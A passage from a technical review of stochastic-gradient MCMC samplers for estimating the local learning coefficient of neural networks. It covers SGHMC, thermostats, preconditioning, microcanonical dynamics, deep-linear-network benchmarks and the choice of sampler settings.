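Here v is the velocity and z is a fresh standard Gaussian draw for each weight. The symbol η, which stood for the random noise in the SGLD formulas, is now a step size. The estimated slope of U is ĝ = (nβ/m) Σ ∇ℓ_i(w) + γ(w - w*), where the sum is over the current minibatch.

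The friction α removes a fraction α of the velocity at every step, so each change to the velocity persists for about 1/α steps. Without the injected noise, the update is gradient descent with momentum, where η is the learning rate and 1 - α is the momentum coefficient. Chen and colleagues suggest values of α such as 0.1 or 0.01. At α = 1, no velocity carries over, and the update is exactly SGLD with ε = 2η.

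The injected noise has to match the friction. With exact gradients and ν = 0, friction reduces the variance of each velocity by a fraction of about 2α per step, and the noise adds 2αη. These effects cancel when the variance is η, the correct value for this step size.

The term ν accounts for noise that the minibatches already add. If the gradient estimate for a weight has error variance S, the minibatch adds η²S to the variance of that weight's velocity at each step. Setting ν = ηS/2 reduces the variance of the injected noise by the same amount. α must be at least ηS/2, since otherwise that variance would be negative.

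In practice S is hard to estimate, and ν = 0 is the simplest choice. *Fully Bayesian Autoencoders with Latent Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2023) uses a separate estimate for each weight. This leaves out the correlations between weights, which *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) includes in its noise model.

### Effective temperature with momentum

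Suppose ν = 0 and the target in one direction is a bowl with stiffness k = nβh + γ. Each step now adds 2αη + η²S to the velocity variance and friction removes a fraction 2α of it, so the variance settles at η(1 + ηS/(2α)). Motion in the bowl keeps exchanging kinetic energy and height, so the position has the same relative excess. The effective temperature is therefore

1 + ηS / (2α)

An exact calculation also includes the discretization error. Eliminating the velocity gives

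u_{t+1} = (2 - α - ηk) u_t - (1 - α) u_{t-1} + noise

and the stationary variance of this process is

s = (1/k) × (1 + ηS/(2α)) / (1 - ηk/(4 - 2α))

A fair comparison with SGLD requires both samplers to move equally fast along flat directions. A push of size x moves a weight by x in the first step, (1 - α)x in the next and so on, for a total of x/α. The injected pushes have variance 2αη, so they add 2η/α to the weight's variance per step, compared with ε for SGLD. Setting ε = 2η/α turns the excess ηS/(2α) into εS/4, which is SGLD's δ. At equal speed, minibatch noise therefore inflates the variance by the same factor with or without momentum.

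Momentum does reduce the discretization error. At α = 0.1 and equal speed, this error is 19 times smaller than in SGLD, so with exact gradients the chain can move about 19 times faster for the same accuracy.

The two-weight bowl from the step-size table shows both effects. Its stiffnesses are about 100,000 and 11, with nβ = 10,000. The SGHMC rows use η = 10⁻⁶, and the last column assumes minibatches of 100 and σ² = h.

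| Sampler | Relaxation time, soft direction | Relative variance in stiff direction, exact gradients | Relative variance in stiff direction, minibatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 182,000 steps | 1.03 | 3.6 |
| SGHMC, α = 0.1 | 9,100 steps | 1.03 | 52 |
| SGHMC, α = 0.01 | 800 steps | 1.03 | 514 |
| SGHMC, α = 0.0066 | 300 steps | 1.03 | 774 |

SGHMC is up to 600 times faster than SGLD with no loss of accuracy when gradients are exact, but with minibatches its samples along the stiff direction are useless. Reducing η until the variance is no worse than SGLD's would also slow SGHMC to about SGLD's speed.

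How much momentum helps therefore depends on the ratio R = S/k, which is nβ/m in a stiff direction when σ² = h. If both samplers may have the same small excess variance, SGHMC is faster along soft directions by a factor of

(1 + R) / (R + α/(2 - α))

At α = 0.1, the gain is a factor of 7.2 for R = 0.1 and 1.9 for R = 1. With nβ = 300 and minibatches of 16, R is about 19 and the gain is only 5%.

Chen and colleagues compared SGHMC with SGLD under conditions that suited momentum. They sampled from a two-dimensional Gaussian with correlation 0.9 and added noise of variance 1 to each gradient. The stiffness along the narrow direction was 10, so R was 0.1 there. SGHMC estimated the covariance matrix more accurately, and its samples were much less correlated with one another.

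The two samplers had almost identical errors, 0.8411 and 0.8412, on the real task of predicting a million film ratings. SGHMC reached a low test error sooner on handwritten digits, but test error measures predictions and is only weak evidence about the width of the sampled distribution.

Control variates could make momentum useful again, because near the checkpoint they may lower R by a factor of about nβ. Combining the two seems more promising than adding momentum to ordinary minibatch gradients.

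### A factor of two in published pseudocode

By the same calculation, the SGHMC algorithm that Hitchcock and Hoogland print for tethered posteriors has twice the matching noise variance. Its drift is ε/2 times the gradient, so η = ε/2 and the matching variance is 2αη = αε, but the printed variance is 2αε. With exact gradients and small steps, the sampled variance in a bowl is then 2/k instead of 1/k.

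This is equivalent to halving both nβ and γ in the target. Since the LLC formula still multiplies by the original nβ, a chain that had fully spread out would give about twice the correct LLC. Halving the noise variance or removing the ½ from the drift fixes the mismatch, though removing the ½ also makes the chain move faster.

The extra factor is in the algorithm as printed, but the code used in the experiments may differ. Hitchcock and Hoogland's SGHMC estimates were close to the true LLC at some step sizes, so if the code does contain the factor, another error must have offset it, such as chains too short to spread out fully.

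### A thermostat for unknown noise

SGHMC needs an estimate of the gradient noise to set ν. *Bayesian Sampling Using Stochastic Gradient Thermostats* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2014) avoids the need for this estimate by adjusting the friction while the chain runs. Friction increases when the weights move too fast on average and decreases when they move too slowly. Physicists use the same device, a Nosé–Hoover thermostat, to hold a simulated material at a fixed temperature.

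In the notation used here, a step of the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) is

v ← (1 - α) v - η ĝ + √(2aη) z

w ← w + v

α ← α + ||v||²/d - η

where d is the number of weights. The injected noise, set by a, stays fixed while α changes. The last line leaves α unchanged when the average squared velocity is η, its correct value. If every weight has gradient noise of variance S, this happens at

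α = a + ηS/2

which is exactly the friction needed to match the injected and minibatch noise together, and the sampler finds it without knowing S.

Ding and colleagues tested this by sampling the mean of a Gaussian from 100 examples, with minibatches of 10. At their larger step size and lower noise setting, the formula predicts that friction will rise to about six times its starting value. SGHMC with ν = 0 would produce a variance about six times too large. In their runs, SGNHT sampled accurately at every setting they tried, while SGHMC was accurate only with small steps and high friction.

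The proof assumes that the noise covariance is the same everywhere. With a single friction value for all weights, the noise must also be equally strong in every direction. Ding and colleagues derive a version with a full matrix of frictions for uneven noise, but it needs d² extra variables. *Relativistic Monte Carlo* (2016) notes that real gradient noise generally fails these conditions, although experiments suggest that thermostats still improve stability and mixing.

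When the noise is uneven, the thermostat corrects only the average temperature. The temperature in direction i becomes

(a + ηS_i/2) / (a + ηS̄/2)

where S̄ is the average of S_i over all directions. Suppose half the directions have noise with ηS_i/2 = a and the rest have none. The noisy directions then have 1.33 times the correct variance and the quiet ones 0.67 times. In a bowl much stiffer than the tether, the LLC estimate would still be right, because each direction contributes half its temperature and the average temperature is 1. Susceptibilities and influence functions would be wrong.

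The thermostat's correction is weakest when only a few directions are noisy, as is likely near a degenerate minimum. If 1% of directions have noise with ηS_i/2 = a, SGHMC gives them twice the correct variance. The thermostat lowers this only to 1.98 times, because the excess in so few directions barely changes the average over all weights.

The thermostat can also be too slow for a short chain. Near equilibrium, the friction takes about α/η steps to adjust, or 2/ε steps, where ε is the SGLD step size that gives the same speed. Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ for their largest networks, which would mean 100 million steps, but their chains had at most 50,000. Multiplying each change in α by a large constant would speed up the adjustment, and Ding and colleagues' derivation allows this. *SGMCMC samplers*, part of the documentation for the SGMCMCJax software library, also lists slow adaptation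 as a drawback.

It also criticizes the simple update above for being sensitive to the step size. Leimkuhler and Shang (2015), in *Adaptive Thermostats for Noisy Gradient Systems*, developed a more accurate way to simulate the same motion. This reduces the discretization error but does not remove the unevenness in the noise.

Hitchcock and Hoogland's thermostat, as printed, has problems similar to those of their SGHMC. It targets an average squared velocity of ε, but a drift of ε/2 requires a target of ε/2. The formula also omits the square on the norm of v. In addition, the thermostat scales the injected noise with the changing friction, so more friction brings more noise. Even with the square restored, no amount of friction could fully cancel the heating from minibatches.

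### One formula for all these samplers

Ma, Chen and Fox (2015), in *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, describe these samplers with a single equation. Let x contain the weights and any extra variables, such as velocities, and let H(x) be minus the logarithm of the joint density to sample. The motion is

dx = [ -(D + Q) ∇H + Γ ] dt + √(2D) dB

The matrix D sets the strength of the random noise and of the matching pull towards high probability. The matrix Q is antisymmetric, so the motion it produces is perpendicular to ∇H and leaves H unchanged. The last term, Γ_i = Σ_j ∂(D_ij + Q_ij)/∂x_j, corrects for D and Q changing with position.

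Any D without negative eigenvalues and any antisymmetric Q leave the target distribution unchanged. Ma and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, every continuous random motion with the target as its stationary distribution has this form for some D and Q.

For SGLD, D is half the identity matrix and Q is zero. A preconditioned sampler replaces the identity with G(w), and RMSProp-SGLD omits the resulting correction, Γ. HMC has D = 0 and a Q that couples each weight to its velocity. SGHMC keeps this Q and adds friction to the velocity part of D. If the friction is constant, Γ is zero and SGHMC needs no correction.

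The formula also shows why HMC goes wrong when minibatches replace exact gradients. The gradient noise acts like a nonzero D, but HMC lacks the matching term D∇H. When the noise acts on the velocities, this term is friction, so adding it gives the same correction that Chen and colleagues found by physical reasoning.

These results are for continuous-time dynamics and don't directly cover a preconditioner based on a running average, which depends on past positions as well as the current one.

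### Preconditioned SGHMC

Springenberg and colleagues combined momentum with RMSProp-style step sizes in a 2016 sampler called scale-adapted SGHMC. Sommer, Diao and colleagues call it one of the most effective extensions of minibatch sampling and use it as their main baseline in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026).

Momentum and per-weight step sizes solve different problems. With exact gradients, momentum speeds up movement along low-curvature directions even when they combine many weights, which per-weight step sizes cannot do. With small minibatches, momentum adds little, and most of the benefit should come from the per-weight step sizes. These also make the effective temperature more even across weights, as they do in RMSProp-SGLD.

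The implementation in pysgmcmc, a library of samplers, adapts its settings during a burn-in of 3,000 steps by default. Fixing the step sizes after burn-in would avoid the bias from a moving preconditioner, as with RMSProp-SGLD.

Hitchcock and Hoogland name preconditioned SGHMC as a natural candidate for future tests, but they did not include it in their own comparison.

### Microcanonical Langevin dynamics

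In SGHMC, minibatch noise heats the chain by making the weights move faster. Microcanonical Langevin dynamics rules this out by fixing the speed. The velocity u always has length 1, and gradients and noise can only turn it:

dw = u dt

du = (I - uuᵀ) [ ∇log p(w)/(d - 1) dt + noise ]

The factor I - uuᵀ removes the part of each push that points along u. An earlier analysis by Robnik and Seljak showed that noise of any strength leaves the target distribution unchanged if it is equally strong in every direction. The noise doesn't have to match a friction term, so one might hope to rely on minibatch noise alone.

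Sommer and colleagues prove that this works in the limit of small steps if the minibatch noise is equally strong in all directions. If it is uneven, with covariance matrix V, an extra drift appears:

½ (I - uuᵀ) V u

When V is a multiple of the identity, Vu points along u and the projection removes it. Otherwise, the drift turns the velocity towards noisier directions, and the target distribution is no longer stationary. This matters in practice because gradient noise in networks is usually very uneven across directions.

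One method rescales each weight by the standard deviation of its gradient noise, which makes the noise equal across weights. It estimates these standard deviations with running averages over about 100 steps. Like RMSProp-SGLD, it ignores correlations between weights and omits the correction for a changing preconditioner.

The samplers were tested on ten-dimensional distributions with added gradient noise that was larger on average than the gradient. The table gives the results for a Gaussian with very uneven widths. For one coordinate θ, the score is the squared error in the average of θ², divided by the variance of θ².

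| Gradient noise | SGLD | SGHMC | Microcanonical, no rescaling | Microcanonical, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Uneven, aligned with coordinates | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.245 | 0.038 |
| Uneven, rotated | 0.189 | 0.235 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| Uneven, rotated, varying with position | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.157 | 0.093 |

SGHMC was never better than SGLD here, which is consistent with the calculation that momentum does not protect against gradient noise. Rescaling made the microcanonical sampler the most accurate of the four whenever the noise was uneven. But for a Gaussian, a score of 0.038 still corresponds to an error of about 28% in the variance, and the same sampler with exact gradients scored 0.0001. On Rosenbrock's function, a curved target, the rescaled sampler scored 0.070 with rotated noise, barely better than SGLD's 0.074.

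Numerical instability was a bigger problem in larger networks. On an image classifier with 428,000 weights, the microcanonical sampler diverged even with rescaling, while SGHMC stayed stable. Sommer and colleagues therefore monitor the change in total energy at each step, which would be zero in a perfect simulation. They undo a step if the change exceeds the 98th percentile of an estimated distribution, and they adjust the step size by 2% when the change is unusually large or small.

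With these additions, the sampler worked on networks with up to 22 million weights. On a language model with 10.8 million weights, it improved predictions at every initial step size tested, over four orders of magnitude, whereas preconditioned SGHMC failed badly when the initial step size was unsuitable.

These network tests measured predictions and uncertainty, so they don't establish that the sampler reproduces a tethered posterior. The safeguard is a particular concern for local measurements because it discards steps by a fixed cutoff instead of a proper accept-or-reject test, so the remaining samples aren't guaranteed to have the right distribution. Near degenerate minima, rescaling would probably also need a lower limit on the noise estimate, similar to the constant a in RMSProp-SGLD.

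## Tests against networks whose answer is known

Most of the calculations so far used quadratic bowls, but the minima of real networks rarely have that shape. To learn how a sampler behaves at a degenerate minimum, researchers need a network whose LLC they can calculate without sampling. Among networks with an exact formula for the LLC, deep linear networks are the most similar to modern ones.

A deep linear network computes a function that a single matrix could compute, but its weights are highly degenerate. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, so the minima form large continuous families. Researchers can also build such networks at any size.

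The mathematician Miki Aoyagi published the formula in 2024. It covers layers of any widths, but it becomes much shorter when every layer has width H. For N weight matrices and a target function that is a matrix of rank K, the formula reduces to

λ = ½K(2H - K) + (N + 1)(H - K)²/(4N) + c

The correction c is a(N - a)/(4N), where a is the remainder when H - K is divided by N. It never exceeds N/16. The first term comes from the rank-K part of the target, which the product of the layers has to reproduce. The second comes from the rest of the product, which has to be zero. A network with ten layers of width 1,000 and a target of rank 500 has 10 million weights and an LLC of 443,750. A quadratic bowl with the same number of weights would have an LLC of 5 million.

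Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, found a simpler way to read Aoyagi's formula for the LLC. The LLC is half the codimension of the set of all weights that reproduce the target exactly. The codimension is the number of independent conditions that weights must satisfy to belong to this set.

### A network with eight weights

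The smallest deep linear network has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx. If the target is zero, the loss is proportional to a²b². This is the cross from earlier, with an LLC of ½. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs can also be worked out by hand, but it has a complication that the cross lacks.

The network's weight matrices are A (first layer) and B (second layer), and the target is again zero. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the loss is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of BA. The loss is zero on three families of weights.

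| Family of minima | Conditions on the eight weights | LLC at a typical point |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B arbitrary | 4 | 2 |
| B = 0, A arbitrary | 4 | 2 |
| A and B both of rank 1, with BA = 0 | 3 | 3/2 |

The third family is defined by three conditions. A has rank 1, so its determinant must be zero, which is one condition. A's outputs then all lie on a single line, and B must send that line to zero, which adds two more. At a typical point of any family, the loss curves upwards in as many directions as there are conditions, and each direction contributes ½ to the LLC.

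The three families meet where all eight weights are zero. The loss there is a polynomial of degree four with no quadratic part, so the Hessian is zero and can't be used to find the LLC. The family with the fewest conditions takes up the most low-loss volume near this point, so the LLC is 3/2. Aoyagi's formula gives the same value for H = 2, K = 0 and N = 2.

The same network with the same target can therefore have minima with different LLCs. Aoyagi's formula gives only the lowest LLC, which affects how researchers interpret the early tests.

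### The first accuracy tests

When Lau and colleagues proposed the SGLD-based estimator, they had checked it against known values only in models with two weights. Furman and Lau (2024) ran the first large test in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. The current version of the paper by Lau and colleagues also includes these experiments and describes them in more detail.

The tests used random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 weights to about 100 million. Every weight was drawn from a Gaussian, and then the rank of each matrix was reduced with probability one half. The training labels were the network's own outputs, so the starting weights were an exact minimum. The sampler was tuned by hand once per size class. On logarithmic axes, the estimates followed the theoretical values up to 100 million weights.

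The estimates were also accurate at minima found by ordinary training. This is useful evidence because real checkpoints come from training, not from a construction with convenient properties.

One of the test's three weaknesses was that it compared estimates at randomly chosen minima with the lowest LLC of any minimum. Furman and Lau acknowledged this difference and expected it to be small.

In a two-layer network with layers of width 100 and a target of rank 50, the LLC has its lowest value, 4,687.5, when both matrices and their product have rank 50. If one matrix is deficient and the other is invertible, changing the deficient matrix can change all 10,000 entries of the product. The LLC is then 5,000, so a perfect sampler would appear to overestimate by 7% when compared against the lowest value. The random procedure left exactly one matrix deficient about half the time. An error of 7% is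 hard to see on a logarithmic plot that spans several powers of ten, but it matters when comparing samplers.

Another weakness is that the plots do not show how often the method failed. The results cover 99 or 100 networks in each of the four smallest classes, but 93 in the 10-million class and 54 in the 100-million class. Some of the missing runs had diverged, and limits on computing time also affected the numbers, but Lau and colleagues do not separate the two causes.

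The noiseless labels also made the sampling problem easier. At the checkpoint, every example has zero loss and zero gradient, so minibatch noise disappears there and stays small nearby. In a one-layer network with 1,000 inputs, at the settings for the larger networks, the variance of the per-example slopes is about 70 times smaller than under the rule σ² = h used earlier. The test therefore gives little evidence about the distortion from minibatch noise, which can be the largest error in a real network.

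Two further experiments used small networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The LLC of these networks is not known, so Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a traditional sampler that uses exact gradients and an accept-or-reject test. The network had two hidden layers of 20 units, and the datasets ranged from 100 to 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave almost the same estimates, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets.

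This agreement shows that using minibatches and skipping the accept-or-reject test did little harm here. However, both chains started at the same weights and used the same step size, so both could have been too short to spread out along soft directions and produced similar underestimates. The labels were again noiseless.

The other experiment tested whether the estimates stay the same when a ReLU layer is rescaled. Dividing the layer's incoming weights by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number changes neither the network's output nor the true LLC. Furman and Lau varied this number over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed the same. But they set the preconditioner by hand to compensate for the rescaling. Together, the rescaling and the preconditioner amount to a change of units, so the result was close to guaranteed, apart from the effect of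 the tether. A harder test would have required the sampler to find the right step sizes itself.

### The benchmark of five samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland turned the deep linear test into a benchmark. They compared SGLD, RMSProp-SGLD, their version of AdamSGLD, SGHMC and the thermostat SGNHT over a range of step sizes and recorded how many runs failed.

The benchmark used four size classes of networks, with about 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights. In its first version, networks in the smallest class had 2 to 10 layers with 50 to 500 units each, and those in the largest had 2 to 40 layers with 500 to 3,000 units each. Every class contained 100 randomly generated problems.

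| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training examples (n) | 1,000,000 |
| Minibatch size (m) | 500 |
| Inverse temperature (β) | 1/log n, so nβ ≈ 72,000 |
| Localization strength (γ) | 1 |
| Steps per chain | 50,000, with the first 45,000 discarded |
| Chains per problem | 1 |

Using one chain per problem made it possible to test more networks with the same amount of computation, but the spread of the scores includes both differences between networks and random differences between chains.

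The first version of the benchmark generated networks the same way as the earlier tests, so it had the same problem with the true value. The revised version fixes this by constructing minima that are certain to have the lowest LLC. Every layer starts as a diagonal matrix with K ones followed by zeros, in the same positions throughout. Random invertible matrices then change the basis between layers, which hides this structure without changing the LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the resulting points special, and the eight-weight network with all its weights at zero is an example.

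Hitchcock and Hoogland also constructed what they call generic points, where each layer has its own random rank and the zeros fall in different positions. These are usually less degenerate. To find the LLC of such a point, a program has to list the families of minima that pass through it, as in the table for the eight-weight network. The number of families grows so quickly with width and depth that they could do this only for small networks.

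Four measures summarise the results for each sampler and step size:

- The relative error is (λ̂ - λ)/λ, averaged over the networks in a class. Zero means that the estimates are right on average.
- The standard deviation of the relative error shows how much accuracy varies from network to network.
- The failure rate is the share of runs that ended in numerical overflow.
- The order preservation rate is the share of pairs of networks that the estimates rank correctly. With 100 networks there are 4,950 pairs, and random guessing would get half of them right.

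The last measure reflects that researchers mostly use LLC estimates to compare checkpoints. A sampler that underestimates every LLC by 30% still ranks every pair correctly.

But ranking the benchmark's networks is much easier than ranking the checkpoints of a training run. Suppose each estimate has an independent random error of 10%. The sampler will almost always rank LLCs of 1,000 and 2,000 correctly, but will rank 1,000 and 1,050 correctly only about 63% of the time. Within a size class, the benchmark networks' widths differ by a factor of four to ten, so many pairs are easy to rank.

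The published description also leaves unclear whether the labels were noisy. This matters because the printed estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss on a single minibatch. Without label noise, that loss is zero on any minibatch, so using only one is harmless. The first version of the paper specifies label noise with variance ¼, but its loss formula compares the outputs with a noiseless target. With noisy labels and 100 outputs, using a single minibatch would typically shift the estimate by about 11,000, while the LLC of a network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs cannot exceed 5,000. The experiments therefore probably used noiseless targets. If they did not, much of the spread in the scores comes from the subtracted minibatch loss and not from the samplers.

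### Results on the larger networks

Every sampler had an average relative error close to zero at some step size. They differed in how wide the range of good step sizes was and in what happened outside it.

RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range than the other three. Among step sizes at which fewer than 10% of runs failed, they also had the best combinations of low average error and low spread. Plain SGLD did worse on both counts. At the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged, so its best scores come only from the networks on which it did not diverge.

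The advantage of the two adaptive samplers was clearest at 1 million and 10 million weights. It was less clear at 100,000 weights, and at 100 million the two were still the best, but by a smaller margin. The benchmark does not show whether the margin would keep shrinking in larger networks.

The adaptive samplers also preserved order over a wider range of step sizes in the larger networks. They preserved it well at smaller steps than they needed for accurate estimates. A small step size may therefore be enough for comparing networks, even if it makes every estimate too low.

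Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD to AdamSGLD because it fails more visibly. Above a certain step size, its estimates suddenly exceed the LLC's upper bound, half the number of weights, by orders of magnitude, and its loss trace has large spikes. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces look normal even when the estimates are already wrong. This fits the earlier calculation that smoothing the gradient adds excess variance in stiff directions.

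The argument is convincing for real networks, because nobody can check their estimates against the right answer. But it only helps with steps that are too large. A step that is too small keeps the samples too close to the checkpoint and produces a smooth loss trace with any of the five samplers. The sudden failure also marks the step size at which the chain becomes unstable, and estimates can be biased even at much smaller steps.

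The benchmark's best scores also depend on knowing the answer when choosing the step size, and researchers who apply the sampler to a real network don't know it. Tuning to a known answer can favor a step size at which errors happen to cancel, as in the earlier example with minibatch noise. This risk is smaller on the benchmark because one step size has to work for 100 networks with different depths and widths, and an accidental cancellation is unlikely to hold for all of them. A sampler that is accurate over a wide range of step sizes is also less likely to owe its accuracy to cancellation, so the width of that range is better evidence than the best score.

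### Special and generic points in small networks

The ranking was different in the small networks, where Hitchcock and Hoogland could also calculate the LLC at generic points. For each sampler, they chose the step size that was most accurate on average.

| Sampler | Special points (more degenerate) | Generic points (less degenerate) |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, widely spread | Accurate, similar to SGHMC |
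| RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD | Slightly too high | Consistently too high, less spread |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate | Accurate, less spread |

SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. RMSProp-SGLD, the benchmark's best sampler for large networks, systematically overestimated the LLC at generic points. Hitchcock and Hoogland say they have no explanation. The cause may be that adaptive samplers omit a drift correction, which tends to make the samples too spread out, but nobody has checked whether this effect is large enough to explain the overestimates.

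Nobody knows whether the overestimate persists in large networks, because the true LLC at a generic point in a large network takes too long to compute. This gap is serious because most evidence for RMSProp-SGLD comes from special points, and there is no strong reason to think that training leads to the most degenerate minimum available.

Plain SGLD probably gives low estimates at special points because its chains don't move far enough from the checkpoint. One example is a network with five layers of width one, a target of zero and a checkpoint where all five weights are zero. Its loss is proportional to the product of the five squared weights, so it is very flat near the checkpoint. With a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a chain of 50,000 steps moves each weight by about 0.16. At the benchmark's settings, the estimate, nβ times the average loss, is then only about 0.02. Exact samples from the tethered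 posterior would give roughly 0.26, and the true LLC is ½.

A larger step size would let the chain reach the region where the loss rises, but a real network also has stiff directions that limit the step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw this conflict when they increased SGLD's step size at special points. The estimates did not improve much, and more runs failed. RMSProp-SGLD probably avoids this underestimate because its step sizes differ between weights.

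The effect should be weaker in wide networks, where each entry of the product is a sum of many terms and smaller changes to each weight raise the loss.

### Single attention heads in a transformer

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared SGLD with RMSProp-SGLD on a small language model, an attention-only transformer with four layers of eight heads each, trained for 75,000 steps on a large collection of text. They estimated the LLC of individual heads at many checkpoints during training, varying only the weights of the head being measured. They repeated this at four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003.

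Nobody knows the true LLC of an attention head, so the estimates can only be checked for consistency. The published comparison shows the second head in the third layer. With RMSProp-SGLD, the curves of LLC against training time agreed better across step sizes than with plain SGLD, and the loss traces had far fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD produced overflow errors, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

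Agreement across step sizes is evidence against errors that vary with the step size. If a chain is too short to spread out, larger steps raise the estimate, and discretization error also grows with the step size. But the curves can still agree when there are errors that do not depend on the step size, such as the pull of the tether along soft directions. The bias from omitting the drift correction can also go undetected, at least in part, because it remains as the step size goes to zero.

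The comparison also uses the same nominal step sizes for both samplers, although RMSProp-SGLD rescales them for each weight. The four values could therefore cover the full range that works well for one sampler but only part of that range for the other. The better stability matches the results on deep linear networks, but the comparison covers only one small model and two of the five samplers.

### From linear networks to real ones

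The argument for trusting LLC estimates in real networks is roughly that the samplers recover the correct LLC in networks with up to 100 million weights and very degenerate minima. Real networks are also large and degenerate, so the estimates should be reasonable there too.

This argument is better supported for size than for degeneracy, because degeneracy comes in many forms and deep linear networks have only a restricted kind. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call these networks "mildly singular". For a general loss function, the lowest LLC is at most half the codimension of the set of minima, but for deep linear networks it always equals this limit. Even at the most degenerate point of such a network, the LLC is the same as at an ordinary point nearby, where each curved direction contributes ½.

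A small nonlinear network can already be more degenerate than this. Take a network with two hidden units and output

a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x)

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function, and let the target be zero. For small b, tanh(bx) is approximately bx - b³x³/3. The output is zero for every x only if a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ are both zero. These are two conditions on four weights, so the rule for linear networks would give an LLC of 1.

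To bound the volume of low-loss weights from below, suppose b₁ and b₂ are no larger than ε^(1/6), where ε is again a loss tolerance. The cubic terms are then at most about √ε for any moderate a₁ and a₂, so they add about ε to the loss. The linear condition must still hold to within √ε, which confines a₁ and a₂ to a strip of width about √ε/ε^(1/6) = ε^(1/3). The pairs (b₁, b₂) fill an area of about ε^(1/3), so the total volume is at least about ε^(2/3). The LLC is therefore at most 2/3, which is below 1.

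The extra volume comes from weights that nearly satisfy the second condition because the b's are small. Deep linear networks have no cubic terms of this kind, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a sampler handles such minima correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland recognise this limitation and call for a wider set of benchmarks with other forms of degeneracy.

Results from deep linear networks may partly transfer to real networks, because parts of real networks have exactly the same structure. An attention head compares positions in a text through the product of two weight matrices, and it writes its output through the product of another two. A group of ReLU units that are active on every input also acts as a linear layer. Samplers that handle products of matrices well should therefore handle some of the degeneracy in a transformer, though nobody has measured what share.

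The benchmark's checkpoints are also easier to sample around than those of a trained language model. Each is an exact minimum of a problem that the network can solve perfectly. In the revised version, the random changes of basis stretch or shrink any direction by a factor of at most about 1.65, which keeps the layers numerically stable. A trained language model has noisy targets, a nonzero gradient at many checkpoints and a much wider spread of curvatures, all of which make sampling harder, as earlier sections described. Even on the benchmark, a chain that scores well may not have fully explored its target distribution.

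Furman and Lau wrote in 2024 that testing the estimator on nonlinear networks would require substantial new mathematics. Some theory exists for small nonlinear networks, including *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), but an upper bound can only show that an estimate is too high, so it cannot detect the underestimates that short chains produce.

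## Choosing settings and recognising a failed chain

Nobody knows the true LLC of a real checkpoint, so researchers must choose settings and judge their chains by other means. Two of the settings, nβ and γ, define the tethered posterior. The step size, minibatch size, chain length and number of chains affect only how accurately the sampler reproduces it. If a longer chain gives a different estimate, the shorter chain was too short, but estimates that differ because γ changed may both be right, since they describe different distributions. Cai calls the width of the tether a "scale index" and the chain length a "consistency control".

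The ratio γ/(nβ) is convenient for comparing studies. It is roughly the curvature above which a direction counts towards the LLC estimate. The percolation and granular models in the table are transformers from *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026). The percolation model learned to fill in grids that contain a connected path from bottom to top, and the granular model learned to predict the motion of colliding grains.

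| Study and network | nβ | γ | γ/(nβ) | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock and colleagues, granular model (430,000 weights) | 1,385 | 1 | 0.0007 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, percolation model (15 million) | 50 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Kreer and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Kreer and colleagues, fine-tuned Pythia-14M | 800 | 50,000 | 63 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
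| Wang and colleagues, 9-billion-weight reward model | 300 | 50,000 | 167 | 10⁻⁷ |

These thresholds are not directly comparable, because curvature depends on the network and on how the loss is averaged. But they differ by a factor of more than 200,000, so the studies may not be measuring the same thing.

A stiffer tether also makes sampling easier. In a flat direction, plain SGLD relaxes in about 2/(εγ) steps, which is 360 steps at the Pythia-2.8B settings and would be 2.5 million with γ = 1 and the same step size. Raising γ can therefore help a chain settle, but it also changes what the chain measures.

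The tether can be so stiff that the loss hardly affects the samples. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that the estimate in a bowl is then proportional to nβ/γ times the total curvature, and no longer counts directions. This suggests doubling nβ, with everything else fixed, as a test. If the estimate hardly changes, the loss sets the spread of the samples in most of the directions that matter. If it doubles, the tether or the short length of the chain sets the spread. If it quadruples, minibatch noise dominates.

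Researchers can also check how far the samples have moved compared with the typical size of the weights. Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own magnitude and changed the model's predictions.

### The tuning procedure

van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *DevInterp*, a Python library for this kind of sampling, warned users that LLC estimation was "more of an art than a science". The 2026 release, Timaeus' *DevInterp*, still comes with a warning that all sampling is sensitive to its settings. Its example uses nβ = 30, a step size of 0.001 and four chains of 200 draws. The library returns a separate LLC for each chain along with the loss traces, which are plots of the loss against the sampling step.

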